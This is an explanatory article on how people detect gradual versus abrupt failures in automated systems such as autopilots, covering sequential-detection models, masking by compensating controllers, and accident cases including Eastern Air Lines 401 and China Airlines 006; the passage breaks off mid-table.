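# Human detection of gradual and abrupt failures in automated systems

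## What gradual, abrupt and silent failures are

Human detection of automation failures is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Aircraft, ships, power stations and cars now run for long stretches under automatic control while a person watches, and that person is often the last safeguard when the automation fails. Regulators and researchers have long suspected that people notice slow failures later than sudden ones. This suspicion combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false, and testing it requires careful definitions of "slow failure" and "later".

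### The monitor's task

In supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop, describes the person's role as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

For example, a pilot levels off at 10,000 feet and selects altitude hold. The autopilot then compares the measured altitude with the selected one and corrects any difference by moving the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. The pilot no longer flies by hand, but still has to watch the instruments, judge whether the readings fit what the autopilot should be doing, and take over if they do not.

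The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects at least one pilot to keep this up the whole time the autopilot is on. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2001), an FAA policy statement on certifying airliner autopilots, lists three things the agency had counted on to keep pilots aware: training and procedures, a dedicated flight deck warning, and cues from the aircraft itself, such as a felt change in attitude (the aircraft's orientation to the horizon) or a change in engine noise. Recent accidents and incidents had persuaded the agency that cues from the aircraft were not enough by themselves.

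### Speed of onset and absence of warning

Engineers who build automatic fault detectors classify faults by how they develop over time. The textbook *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* uses "abrupt" for faults that suddenly change a plant's behaviour and "incipient" for those that gradually degrade its performance. The FAA's 2014 guidance on approving flight guidance systems, *AC 25.1329-1C*, makes a similar distinction for autopilots. In a "hardover", a control or display quickly goes to full displacement, while in a "slowover" it moves away from the correct value over a relatively long period. The FAA's main concerns with slowovers are the delay before the crew recognises the situation and the effect on the flight path.

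Those definitions describe the machine, but human detection depends on the effect that a person could see. In this sense, an abrupt failure has an effect that becomes noticeable at once or within a few seconds, while a gradual failure has an effect that grows slowly from a size too small to notice. Control engineers also separate a fault from a failure. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation from the standard condition and a failure as a permanent loss of the ability to perform a function. In research on human monitors, "failure" usually covers both.

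Passive failures, in which the automation stops acting and nothing visible happens at first, show why a failure has to be labelled by its effect rather than its cause. *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) describes a study in which 18 airline pilots flew 702 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In one kind of failure, the autopilot simply stopped responding to its input signals in pitch or roll. In another, the "softover", it also moved the controls, enough to change pitch by about 0.25 degrees a second or roll by about 0.3. The passive failure was instantaneous inside the autopilot, but the aircraft flew on much as before. With only the ordinary instrument flags to help them, the pilots missed 21 of 72 passive failures but only 2 of 72 softovers, even though the softovers moved the aircraft slowly.

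A silent failure is one that the automation does not announce, whether its effect develops gradually or abruptly. In aviation, both gradual and abrupt failures occur in announced and silent forms. The announced examples below come from the FAA's policy statement. The silent ones come from *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997), which reports two studies of autopilot malfunctions with instrument-rated pilots in a light-aircraft simulator.

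| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A servo, the motor that moves a control surface, fails. The autopilot disconnects at once, with a sound and a warning light. | The roll servo runs to its stop and the aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second. |
| **Gradual** | The autopilot works for some time close to the largest roll correction it can make, and an alert sounds before it disconnects. | The attitude indicator drifts slowly, and the autopilot banks the aircraft to match the false reading. |

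The drifting attitude indicator is hard to classify because the autopilot was working correctly on bad data. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, a commentary on Skraaning and Jamieson's account of automation failure, discusses how the concept runs into limits as the boundary of the system is drawn more widely. The boundary makes little practical difference to the person watching, because either way the aircraft is in a bank that nobody intended.

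People can miss a failure even when the system announces it. In Beringer and Harris's first study, a runaway trim motor set off a steady light and a steady high-pitched tone, but 2 of the 29 pilots never heard the tone, possibly because of hearing loss. The same malfunction was masked at first. Masking occurs when automation compensates for a fault, so that the quantity being monitored looks normal while the fault grows. The FAA warns that an autopilot can hide uneven engine thrust in this way, as one did on China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985.

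### Three ways of being late

Detection time is the time from the start of a failure to the moment a person recognises it. Deviation at detection is how far the system is by then from where it should be. Remaining margin is the time or distance left for recovery. A long detection time does not necessarily mean a large deviation and a thin margin, though people often speak as if it did. In an invented example, an aircraft holding 10,000 feet, with 1,000 feet of clear air beneath it, begins to sink at a steady rate.

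| Failure | Sink rate | Noticed after | Height lost | Height left | Time left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 50 feet a second | 8 seconds | 400 feet | 600 feet | 12 seconds |
| Gradual | 2 feet a second | 60 seconds | 120 feet | 880 feet | 440 seconds |

The pilot takes more than seven times as long to notice the gradual failure, but has lost less height by then and has more time left. With a steady rate *r* and a detection time *t*, the deviation at detection is *r* × *t*, and the time left before the aircraft has lost a height *L* is *L*/*r* − *t*. The gradual failure produces the larger deviation only if detection time increases by a larger factor than the rate decreases. Here the rate is 25 times lower, so the pilot would have to miss the sink for more than 200 seconds to lose more height than in the abrupt case.

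Real failures do not always keep a steady rate, and simulator results differ on whether slower failures do less harm. In Beringer and Harris's first study, one malfunction rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees a second and another at 1 degree a second. Pilots who disconnected the autopilot without trying anything else first took an average of 5.9 seconds to do so in the faster roll and 11.7 seconds in the slower one. If the rates held steady, the aircraft would have banked roughly 35 degrees in the faster roll and 12 in the slower, so the slower failure did less harm even though pilots took longer to respond. In the second study, however, the drifting attitude indicator led to an average maximum bank of 48 degrees, compared with 38 for the much faster servo runaway. Those maxima cover the whole episode up to recovery, so they include any banking after the pilot noticed the failure.

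Margin and deviation are easy to confuse when the system is already moving. Vreuls and colleagues reported the "altitude used" between failure and response, which was 146 feet for passive failures and 68 feet for softovers when the pilots had no added warning. These figures measure margin consumed rather than deviation, because the aircraft was descending to land at about 640 feet a minute and would have used much of that height with a working autopilot. The margin consumed still matters a good deal, since these failures began no more than 450 feet above the ground.

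Detection time is hard to measure because an experimenter cannot see recognition happen, so most studies record the first response instead. In a report on helicopter pilots, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses "detection time" for the period from the onset of a failure to the first movement of the appropriate control. But pilots can respond before they know what is wrong. When the attitude indicator drifted, Beringer and Harris's pilots took an average of 22 seconds to first bring the wings level and 49 seconds to offer a first diagnosis. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, a comparison using ice accumulation and an engine failure, found several late detections in manual flight that seemed to occur because pilots were correcting for the problem without being aware of it.

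Averages can also leave out the worst cases. Three pilots in Beringer and Harris's first study never diagnosed a slow pitch failure, and the researchers excluded their scores from the mean.

### The claim, and what can pass for slowness

The claim under test is that people notice gradual failures later than abrupt ones. The stronger form, which worries regulators, adds that by the time people notice a gradual failure, the system has strayed further and there is less room to recover. In its policy statement, the FAA wrote that some autopilot failures change an aircraft's attitude at rates the crew may not perceive, and so "remain undetected until the airplane reaches significant attitude deviations". The statement stemmed from an incident that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, began examining in 1991. The crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet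 saw failure lights for the navigation system, cross-checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep right bank. It lost nearly 10,000 feet before they recovered. The investigation showed that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so slowly that the crew would barely feel it.

A case like that cannot show how much of the delay was due to the slowness of the failure, because at least four other factors tend to accompany slow failures.

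One is the size of the fault. A slow failure is smaller than a fast one at every moment until both reach the same end point, so comparing slow failures with fast ones can turn into comparing small failures with large ones. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research (Gawron, 2019), describes an experiment by Gai and Curry in which two pilots monitored automatic landings while errors gradually developed in the glide slope or airspeed indicator. The pilots detected larger errors sooner. But abrupt failures can be small too. Manders and Biswas (2003), in *FDI of Abrupt Faults with Combined Statistical Detection and Estimation*, stress that "abrupt" describes a fault's timing, not its magnitude, and they tested their automatic detector on sudden changes of only a few per cent in the stiffness of a simulated spring. A fair test of human monitors would compare slow failures with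 sudden ones of the same final size.

Salience, or how strongly the available cues stand out, is harder to hold constant. Without added warnings, Vreuls and colleagues' pilots took 15.7 seconds on average to respond to passive failures and 7.2 seconds to respond to softovers. A general caution light barely shortened the response to passive failures. When a panel also showed which axis had failed, the mean fell to 8.4 seconds, no longer reliably different from the softover figure, even though the warning system needed 5 seconds to detect the failure. Most of the original gap therefore came from a lack of cues that a better display could supply.

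Distraction delays the detection of both slow and fast failures. Gawron cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures in a system they were only watching. Slow failures are more affected because they leave more time for something else to distract the person monitoring the system, as a landing-gear light distracted the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 in 1972.

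The last is a deliberate choice to wait, which may be the easiest to mistake for slow detection. Many of Beringer and Harris's pilots held the controls against the autopilot, or steered through it, before disconnecting it, so they had clearly noticed something. Of 29 pilots, 10 did this when the aircraft rolled at 6 degrees a second, 13 when it rolled at 1 degree a second, and 17 when it pitched at 0.2 degrees a second. In that slowest case, pilots who disconnected the autopilot without overriding it first took 17.7 seconds on average, and those who overrode it first took 46.2. Some described their policy as "Fly through mild failures; disconnect for severe failures". They could have sensible reasons for this. Some flying organisations prefer pilots to work with an autopilot that has a mild fault, and an owner who watches the fault for a while can save a technician time. Since slow failures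 look mild, a study that times only the disconnection will count some of this deliberate waiting as slow detection.

No single kind of study can separate all of these. Accident investigations record real consequences but seldom cover the slow failures that crews caught early. Simulators let experimenters set the speed and size of a failure and time the response of pilots or drivers, but the failures are usually less surprising. Vreuls and colleagues gave each pilot 39 recorded approaches and acknowledged that the pilots must soon have realised that failures were coming on every one. Laboratory tasks are less realistic but let experimenters vary one thing at a time, such as the rate of a change, the length of the watch or the reliability of the automation. Results do not always carry over from one setting to another. Gawron found sparse and contradictory evidence on whether people detect failures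 better while controlling a system or while watching automation control it. Ephrath and Curry's professional pilots did better watching during simulated landings, but Kessel and Wickens's subjects did better controlling in a simpler tracking task.

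## Theoretical reasons why slow failures are hard to notice

A gradual failure could escape notice for at least three reasons. Its early effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation, so evidence of it builds up slowly. The observer's sense of what is normal may shift along with the failure. The automation may also hide the fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. These mechanisms predict different combinations of detection time, deviation at detection and remaining margin. Not all of them support the stronger claim that slow failures deviate further than abrupt ones before someone detects them.

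### Accumulating evidence

Instrument readings fluctuate even when everything works, so one odd reading is weak evidence of a failure, and an observer who wants to avoid false alarms has to consider several. In sequential detection, the observer decides after each reading whether to declare a failure or wait for another reading. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the theory in the 1940s for an observer choosing between two hypotheses, one of which is true throughout.

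A monitor's problem is slightly different because the process starts out normal and fails at an unknown moment. An hour of normal readings should not offset the first signs of failure. The cumulative sum test prevents this by keeping a running total that never falls below zero. Each reading raises the total if it looks more like a failure and lowers it if it looks normal. The observer declares a failure when the total reaches a threshold, *h*.

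Suppose the readings carry independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the observer knows that a failure would shift them by an amount *d*. The best score for a reading *x* is *dx* − *d*²/2, the logarithm of how many times likelier the reading is after a failure than before one. During normal operation the score averages −*d*²/2, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After a failure it averages +*d*²/2, and the total needs about 2*h*/*d*² readings to reach the threshold *h*. Setting *h* at 5 means waiting until the recent readings are about 150 times likelier under a failure than under normal operation. At that threshold a shift of 1 takes about 10 readings to detect and a shift of 0.1 takes about 1,000, so small failures are very slow to detect even when they are abrupt.

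If the failure grows by *r* with each reading and the observer knows this slope, the deviation at the *n*th reading is *rn* and the average score is (*rn*)²/2. The scores add up to about *r*²*n*³/6, which reaches the threshold when *n* is about the cube root of 6*h*/*r*². The table uses both formulas with *h* = 5 and a deviation of 2 as the point where recovery becomes impossible.

| Failure | Readings to detection | Deviation at detection | Readings left for recovery |
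|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 10 | 1 | No limit |
| Step of 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | No limit |
| Ramp of 0.1 per reading | 14 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Ramp of 0.01 per reading | 67 | 0.67 | 133 |
| Ramp of 0.001 per reading | 311 | 0.31 | 1,689 |

Making a ramp ten times slower multiplies the detection time by about 4.6 but cuts the deviation at detection by more than half. For an observer of this kind, slow failures therefore take longer to notice but have not done more harm by then. But this observer knows the slope in advance, forgets nothing and knows exactly what normal readings look like, none of which is true of human monitors.

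People can accumulate evidence in roughly this way. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall let observers choose how many looks to take before deciding whether a signal was present. The observers seemed able to add up what they saw across looks, as the best procedure requires, although some common training methods made them less efficient at this.

Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, built a model of the human monitor on the same principle. Its first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting the next reading from past readings and a description of how the process normally behaves. The difference between the predicted and actual readings is the residual, which averages zero during normal operation. The second stage adds up the residuals and signals a failure when the sum crosses a threshold. Gai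 (1975), who set out the model in the doctoral thesis *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, first assumed that people respond when a single residual is large enough. But the residuals at the moments when people pressed the button were unremarkable, so Gai used a running sum instead, subtracting a small allowance from each residual and resetting the sum whenever it pointed towards normal operation.

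The thesis tested the model on two graduate students. They watched a horizontal bar jitter around a central line and pressed one of two buttons when they thought its average position had moved up or down. In some sessions the shift was a step, completed within a second. The largest step was six times the smallest. One student took an average of 20.9 seconds to detect the smallest step and 4.2 seconds for the largest, and the other took 17.0 and 3.1 seconds. Detection time was roughly inversely proportional to step size, so it followed 1/*d* rather than the 1/*d*² of the ideal formula. One likely reason is that the students never knew which of four sizes was coming, so they could not tailor their scoring to it. Someone who just adds up residuals accumulates them at a rate proportional to *d*.

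In another session the average position drifted steadily, and the steepest ramp was six times as steep as the shallowest. One student took an average of 5.3 seconds to detect the steepest ramp and 12.3 to detect the shallowest, and the other took 5.7 and 13.2. Both therefore took about 2.3 times as long to detect the shallowest ramp. Simple adding up predicts a factor of 2.4, the square root of six, while the ideal formula predicts 3.3. Because the shallowest ramp was six times slower but took only 2.3 times as long to detect, it had moved the bar only about 40 per cent as far as the steepest when the students noticed it.

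The students knew that a shift would come in every trial, which no monitor of real automation can assume. Such expectations strongly affect where people set the threshold. When Gai ended every trial after exactly ten seconds, the mean detection time for the smallest step fell from 20.9 to 4.4 seconds in one student and from 17.0 to 4.8 in the other. Part of that drop was inevitable because no detection could take longer than ten seconds. To match the rest, Gai had to allow the risk of false alarms in the model to grow as the deadline approached. A monitor who has not seen a failure in years has the opposite incentive, to set a higher threshold, which lengthens every detection time in the table.

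*Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) applied the model to the automatic-landing experiment that Gawron reviewed, which used a Boeing 707 simulator. Gawron describes both subjects as pilots, but by Gai's account one had flown only the simulator. In the first set of landings, the error in the airspeed or glide slope reading appeared within a fraction of a second. In the second, it built up with a time constant of 20 seconds, so it would normally reach about 63 per cent of its final size in that time. The airspeed errors had the same final sizes in both sets, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the speed of onset.

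The subjects took much longer to detect errors that developed more slowly. One subject's mean detection times for airspeed errors ranged from 6.3 to 20.8 seconds in the first set and from 20.2 to 62.4 seconds in the slower second set, about three times as long at every error size. The other subject took two to three and a half times as long. Yet the errors were no larger when the subjects noticed them. After 20.2 seconds, the largest airspeed error would have reached only about 64 per cent of its final size, whereas in the first set the subjects faced the full error almost from the start.

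Gai attributed the longer times mainly to the slower onset, but the second set also had slower background disturbances, and there were only two subjects. The model's success on the second set is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gai adjusted one of its parameters to fit the new data.

The model represents divided attention by treating an instrument as noisier the less time the monitor spends on it. Gai expected a pilot to spend about 40 per cent of the time on the glide slope indicator and only 10 per cent on airspeed. This could help explain why both subjects generally noticed glide slope errors sooner than airspeed errors, although the sizes of errors in the two instruments are hard to compare.

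### A moving baseline

Accumulating evidence works only if the observer compares each reading with what it should be. This comparison is imperfect even in Gai and Curry's model, because after a step failure the Kalman filter treats part of the false reading as normal movement of the process and shifts its predictions by that part. The residual settles at a fraction of the true error, which is still enough for the sum to grow. An observer with no firm idea of the correct value could shift their expectations by the whole error, leaving no residual to add up.

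During a steady drift of *r* per reading, someone who compares the present reading with the average of the last *T* readings sees a gap of about *rT*/2, because that average reflects the value about *T*/2 readings ago. Someone who instead remembers how things looked *T* readings ago sees a gap of *rT*. With *T* = 100 and *r* = 0.001, these gaps are 0.05 and 0.1, and they stay the same size as the drift continues. If either person reacts only to a gap of 1, the drift will never prompt a reaction unless noise triggers a false alarm. After 5,000 readings, the system could be 5 units from where it should be without either person reacting.

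A fixed reference, an unchanging record of correct behaviour, removes this blind spot. Someone who compares each reading with the original value sees a gap of 1 after 1,000 readings. A drift ten times slower would take 10,000 readings to produce the same gap, but it would still reach the criterion at the same deviation.

Watching for longer does not necessarily help the observer with the moving baseline. In principle, the observer could add up even a gap of 0.05 until it became convincing, which would take about 4,000 readings by the step formula. But a practical monitor ignores very small discrepancies. Gai and Curry's model does this by subtracting an allowance from each residual, so if the gap is smaller than the allowance, the sum keeps falling back to zero.

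If the baseline moves, observers should therefore miss any drift below a certain rate. For example, an observer who averages the last 100 readings and reacts to a gap of 1 will never notice a drift slower than 0.02 per reading, however far it goes. The deviation can then grow until no margin is left. Unlike slow accumulation, this mechanism can support the stronger claim about gradual failures.

Abrupt failures can also become hard to notice against a moving baseline, but only after a period in which they are visible. If the readings jump by 1.5, the gap between them and the average starts at 1.5 and shrinks as new readings enter the average, falling below 1 after about 33 readings. Someone who was looking elsewhere during that time would return to a reading that seemed normal. Marking the correct value on the display should therefore help people greatly with slow drifts but make little difference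 to jumps they are watching for. An experiment could test this by showing people the same drift with and without the mark.

Some monitoring tasks have a fixed reference. A pilot holding 10,000 feet, for example, can compare the altimeter with the selected altitude. In other tasks the correct value changes over time. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of industrial batch processes, in which variables have to follow a particular path over time. Operators need special training or a special display to know what the reading should be at each stage. Bainbridge recommends showing them target values, but points out that a computer able to generate the right targets could also do the checking.

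Keeping records does not ensure that operators notice a slow failure. Plants have often required operators to write down readings at intervals, partly to keep their attention on a process that rarely changes, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A log contains a fixed reference, but someone still has to compare new readings with earlier ones.

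### Masking

Both previous mechanisms apply only when the failure affects the quantity the person is watching. Masking prevents that effect for as long as the automation can keep increasing its correction.

In a toy example, a fault pushes a process away from its target, and the push grows by 0.1 units every second. The process moves at a speed equal to the uncorrected part of the push. A controller cancels the push exactly until it reaches its authority limit, the largest correction it can apply. This limit is 10 units, so the controller reaches it after 100 seconds. The person monitoring the process watches only the output, notices a deviation of 1, and can no longer recover the process once the deviation reaches 20.

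| Arrangement | Person notices at | Deviation reaches 20 at | Time left | Size of push when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 4.5 seconds | 20 seconds | 15.5 seconds | 0.4 |
| Controller holds its maximum correction | 104.5 seconds | 120 seconds | 15.5 seconds | 10.4 |
| Controller disconnects at its limit | 100.1 seconds | 102 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 10.0 |

In the second row, masking delays detection by 100 seconds without reducing the time left afterwards. But the person faces a push more than 20 times larger than in the first row, and would feel all of it if they switched the controller off. In the third row, the controller disengages by itself. The full push of 10 units acts at once, so the person experiences a gradual fault as an abrupt failure.

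Slower faults normally leave a person more time to respond. If the push grew at a tenth of the rate, a person with no controller would have about 49 seconds left after noticing. With a controller that disconnects at its limit, the person would still have only about 2 seconds, because the push at that moment equals the authority limit however slowly it built up. Masking therefore removes the main protection that a gradual failure offers. It also makes detection time depend mostly on the controller, since the fault stays hidden for the authority limit divided by the rate at which the push grows, however closely the person watches the output.

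Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Complete breakdowns are easier to spot. Bainbridge recommended that the automation monitor the variables for unusual movement as well as control them. In the toy example, the correction reaches half its limit after 50 seconds. An alert at that point would leave another 50 seconds, with the output still on target, before the correction reached its limit.

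In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman blamed automation's lack of feedback more than automation itself. He cited China Airlines 006 and a fuel leak that a flight crew reported to NASA's confidential safety reporting system in 1987. The leaking aircraft had levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer saw the fuel level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. The captain sent the officer to look at the wing from the cabin, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. It was losing a large amount of fuel and was already about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

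The autopilot had been gradually turning the wheel to keep the wings level. All three crew members could see the wheel, but neither pilot noticed the correction until the fuel gauge gave them a reason to look. Showing the correction may therefore not be enough if it changes slowly and nobody has a particular reason to check it. People could miss a gradual change in the wheel's position for the same reasons that they miss a drift in the output.

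Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the cause. In Norman's view, an autopilot that is intelligent enough to fly the aircraft but can't make such a remark leaves the crew worse informed than a human colleague would.

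Human colleagues do not always speak up, though. In another of Norman's cases, a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer had not realised that the captain was incapacitated, because this captain rarely answered callouts anyway. United Airlines had earlier run a simulator study in which captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman uses these cases to argue that poor feedback causes trouble even without automation. They also weaken the thought experiment, which depends on a first officer who comments freely and a captain who listens.

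Researchers who study how organisations cope with disruption describe a broader version of masking. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat call it "decompensation" when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. At first, compensation keeps performance close to normal while the disturbance grows. Then the compensation runs out and performance collapses, often quickly. Their examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, where people and equipment supply the compensation. A fire commander may hold a fire in check for some time by committing more and more reserves, but the state of the fire will not show how few remain.

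According to the decompensation account, the useful warning sign is the effort a system needs to maintain its performance. Two systems can have identical outputs while one uses 5 per cent of its capacity and the other 95 per cent. Someone who monitors only performance cannot tell them apart. If the second system fails, the failure will seem sudden to them, even if the trouble began long before.

### Failing obviously and degrading gracefully

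Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". This conflicts with the common engineering goal of graceful degradation, where a damaged system loses performance gradually instead of stopping. Lists comparing people with machines had counted graceful degradation as a human strength. Bainbridge advised designers not to copy it in computers, because it makes failures harder to monitor.

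There are reasonable arguments both for disconnecting early and for waiting. If the toy controller disconnected with an alarm as soon as its correction reached 1 unit, the person would learn of the fault after 10 seconds, while the push was still small, and would have about 12 seconds to act. If it waited until the authority limit, the person would have about 2 seconds. But disconnecting early would also force the person to take over from a controller that could have held the output steady for another 90 seconds. If the fault had stopped growing at 5 units, the controller could have corrected for it indefinitely, and the only danger would have come from the handover.

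Bainbridge suggests automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to remain under control, so someone must be ready to take over. Manual skills fade without practice, and a formerly experienced operator may set the process swinging back and forth around its target. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Noticing a failure at once would be of little use to an operator who has only a few seconds to respond but needs minutes.

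Designers can partly avoid the conflict between compensating for a fault and revealing it. The automation would keep compensating, so that performance degrades gracefully, but would also show the person that its corrections were growing. This is close to what Norman proposed, and it would preserve the extra time that compensation gives the person to respond.

An alert based on the automation's corrections would not remove the detection problem, because normal corrections fluctuate too. An autopilot constantly adjusts for gusts, and a plant controller responds to changes in materials and demand. An alert triggered by small corrections would produce many false alarms, while one triggered only by large corrections would leave less time to respond. The designer has to choose a threshold, much as the human monitor does in sequential detection. Norman thought single-threshold alarms were already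 so numerous that they caused problems of their own. He wanted continuous feedback in a more natural form, but in 1989 he thought nobody yet knew how to provide it.

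## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators reconstruct how people responded to unexpected failures. Three of the four accidents described here involved errors that grew slowly: a descent, a roll and a drift off course. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated all three. In the fourth, Air France Flight 447, the automation failed abruptly and the pilots noticed within seconds but still lost control.

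### A descent that followed a mode change

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami when the green light confirming that the nose landing gear was down and locked failed to come on. The crew of the Lockheed L-1011 broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades while they looked into the problem. At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. About six minutes later the aircraft flew into the ground. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

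The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) lists no aircraft malfunction before impact except two burnt-out bulbs in the landing gear indicator. The autopilot worked as designed, but it had probably stopped holding altitude nearly five minutes before the crash.

On the L-1011, a pilot could cancel altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control wheel with a force of about 15 pounds. The autopilot would stay on, but it would hold the aircraft's pitch attitude instead of its altitude, and the pilots could change that attitude with light pressure on the wheel. This had some logic, since a pilot who pushes the wheel usually wants the aircraft to respond. But the autopilot's engagement lever did not move, and no disconnect warning appeared. The only normal signs of the change were that a light above the instrument panel went out and the letters "ALT"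 disappeared from a display in front of each pilot.

At 23:37:24, 288 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered a slight downward acceleration of 0.04 g, and the aircraft began to descend at about 200 feet a minute. At about that moment, the captain was telling the second officer to go below the flight deck and check the nose wheel. The NTSB thought the captain might have accidentally pushed the control wheel while turning to speak.

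Even the missing "ALT" may not have been visible to both pilots. The pitch computers of the aircraft's two autopilots were mismatched, so one released altitude hold at 15 pounds of force and the other at 20. With the captain's autopilot engaged, a push between those two values would have cancelled altitude hold while the first officer's display still showed it as active. Investigators could not determine which autopilot was on, but they believed it was the first officer's. That autopilot could not have produced this false indication, so they concluded that the mismatch was not critical.

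The aircraft lost 100 feet in the 30 seconds before anyone raised the nose. The NTSB treats this as the time the crew took to recognise the loss of altitude. But the correction coincided with a turn that air traffic control had just requested, so it is hard to be sure what prompted the correction. Whoever made it stopped the descent without restoring altitude hold. The first officer must have been using the autopilot controls at about this time to select the new heading, but seems not to have noticed that the altitude light was out.

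The aircraft would now stay level only while its thrust and pitch remained in balance. Beginning 160 seconds before impact, someone reduced power several times. Investigators ruled out the automatic throttle because it moved all three throttles together, whereas the recorder showed the engines losing power at different times. They believed one or both pilots had reduced power on purpose, probably because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted. A pilot who thought the autopilot was holding altitude would have seen no danger in this. But altitude hold was off, so the power reductions and slight nose-down movements of the controls put the aircraft into a descent.

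The following table gives heights and times from the accident report, with average descent rates calculated from them.

| Time | Seconds before impact | Height | Average descent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:39:32, first power reduction | 160 | About 2,000 feet | |
| 23:40:38, altitude chime | 94 | 1,750 feet | 4 feet a second |
| About 23:41:37, controller's reading | About 35 | 900 feet | 14 feet a second |
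| 23:42:12, impact | 0 | Ground level | 26 feet a second |

When the aircraft passed 1,750 feet, it had 94 seconds left. At its initial rate of descent, it would have had more than seven minutes. The pilots reduced power several times on the way down, and the aircraft was banking into a turn at the end. A failure that starts slowly can speed up and leave less time for recovery than its initial rate suggests.

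The crew had one automatic alert early in this descent, a half-second chime at 23:40:38 indicating that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. The cockpit voice recorder picked up the chime, but no one mentioned it or changed the aircraft's pitch. An amber light should have kept flashing after the chime stopped, but on Eastern's L-1011s it did not operate below 2,500 feet.

About a minute later, a controller saw an altitude of 900 feet beside the flight's symbol on the radar display. The controller asked how things were "comin' along out there", and the crew asked to turn back towards the airport. The controller cleared them to turn. The radar system sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for up to three sweeps, and the crew had sounded untroubled, so the controller assumed they were in no immediate danger and returned to five other flights.

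At 23:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The captain asked what he meant. The first officer said, "We're still at two thousand, right?" and the captain exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" The aircraft hit the ground in a 28-degree left bank five seconds after the first officer's question about the altitude.

The detection time in this accident depends on which event counts as the start of the failure. It was 281 seconds from the probable loss of altitude hold, 153 seconds from the first power reduction and 87 seconds from the chime. The mode change was abrupt but had little effect until the pilots changed the power. Someone studying the autopilot would call this an abrupt failure, or no failure at all, but it would look gradual on the altimeter.

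The descent was large enough to notice on the altimeter. The selected altitude was 2,000 feet, and a pilot who compared it with the altimeter at any time in the last minute and a half would have seen a difference of at least 250 feet. The NTSB concluded that nobody was looking. The first officer was trying to free a jammed light fitting, while the captain was helping and giving orders to the others. It was a moonless night over unlit marshland, so there was little to see outside. The slowness of the descent probably mattered because the crew felt no jolt that might have made them check the altimeter.

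Their training may have made this more likely. Eastern did not allow its crews to fly the L-1011 in the mode the autopilot had reverted to, and the NTSB thought this restriction might have left pilots with a poor understanding of that mode. The crew of Flight 401 did not know how little force on the wheel could change the aircraft's attitude in it.

### An autopilot that reached its limit

Flight 401's instruments plainly showed the descent that its crew missed, but on China Airlines Flight 006 the main flight instruments looked almost normal for the first few minutes because the autopilot was compensating for a fault. The Boeing 747SP was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 when it met light turbulence while cruising at 41,000 feet. The automatic speed control pulled the throttles back and then, at about 10:11:10, pushed them forward again. Three engines responded,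 but the outer engine on the right wing stayed at low power and stopped producing thrust about a minute and a half later.

The crew noticed the engine fault promptly. The flight engineer saw that the engine's gauge readings were not changing with the throttle, moved the throttle by hand to check, and told the captain. But the captain did not notice how much control input the autopilot was applying to keep the aircraft level.

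With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The proper correction was to use the rudder, which this autopilot could not control. It could only roll the aircraft to the left with the control surfaces on the wings, which also turned the pilots' control wheels to the left. The autopilot could apply the equivalent of only about 23 degrees of wheel movement. The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show how it reached that limit.

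| Time | Control wheel | Bank | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left | The engine is running at low power |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left | The engine has now stopped producing thrust |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | About 3° left | The autopilot reaches its limit |
| 10:13:58 | Close to the limit | Level | The aircraft is rolling slowly to the right |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right | The aircraft is descending |
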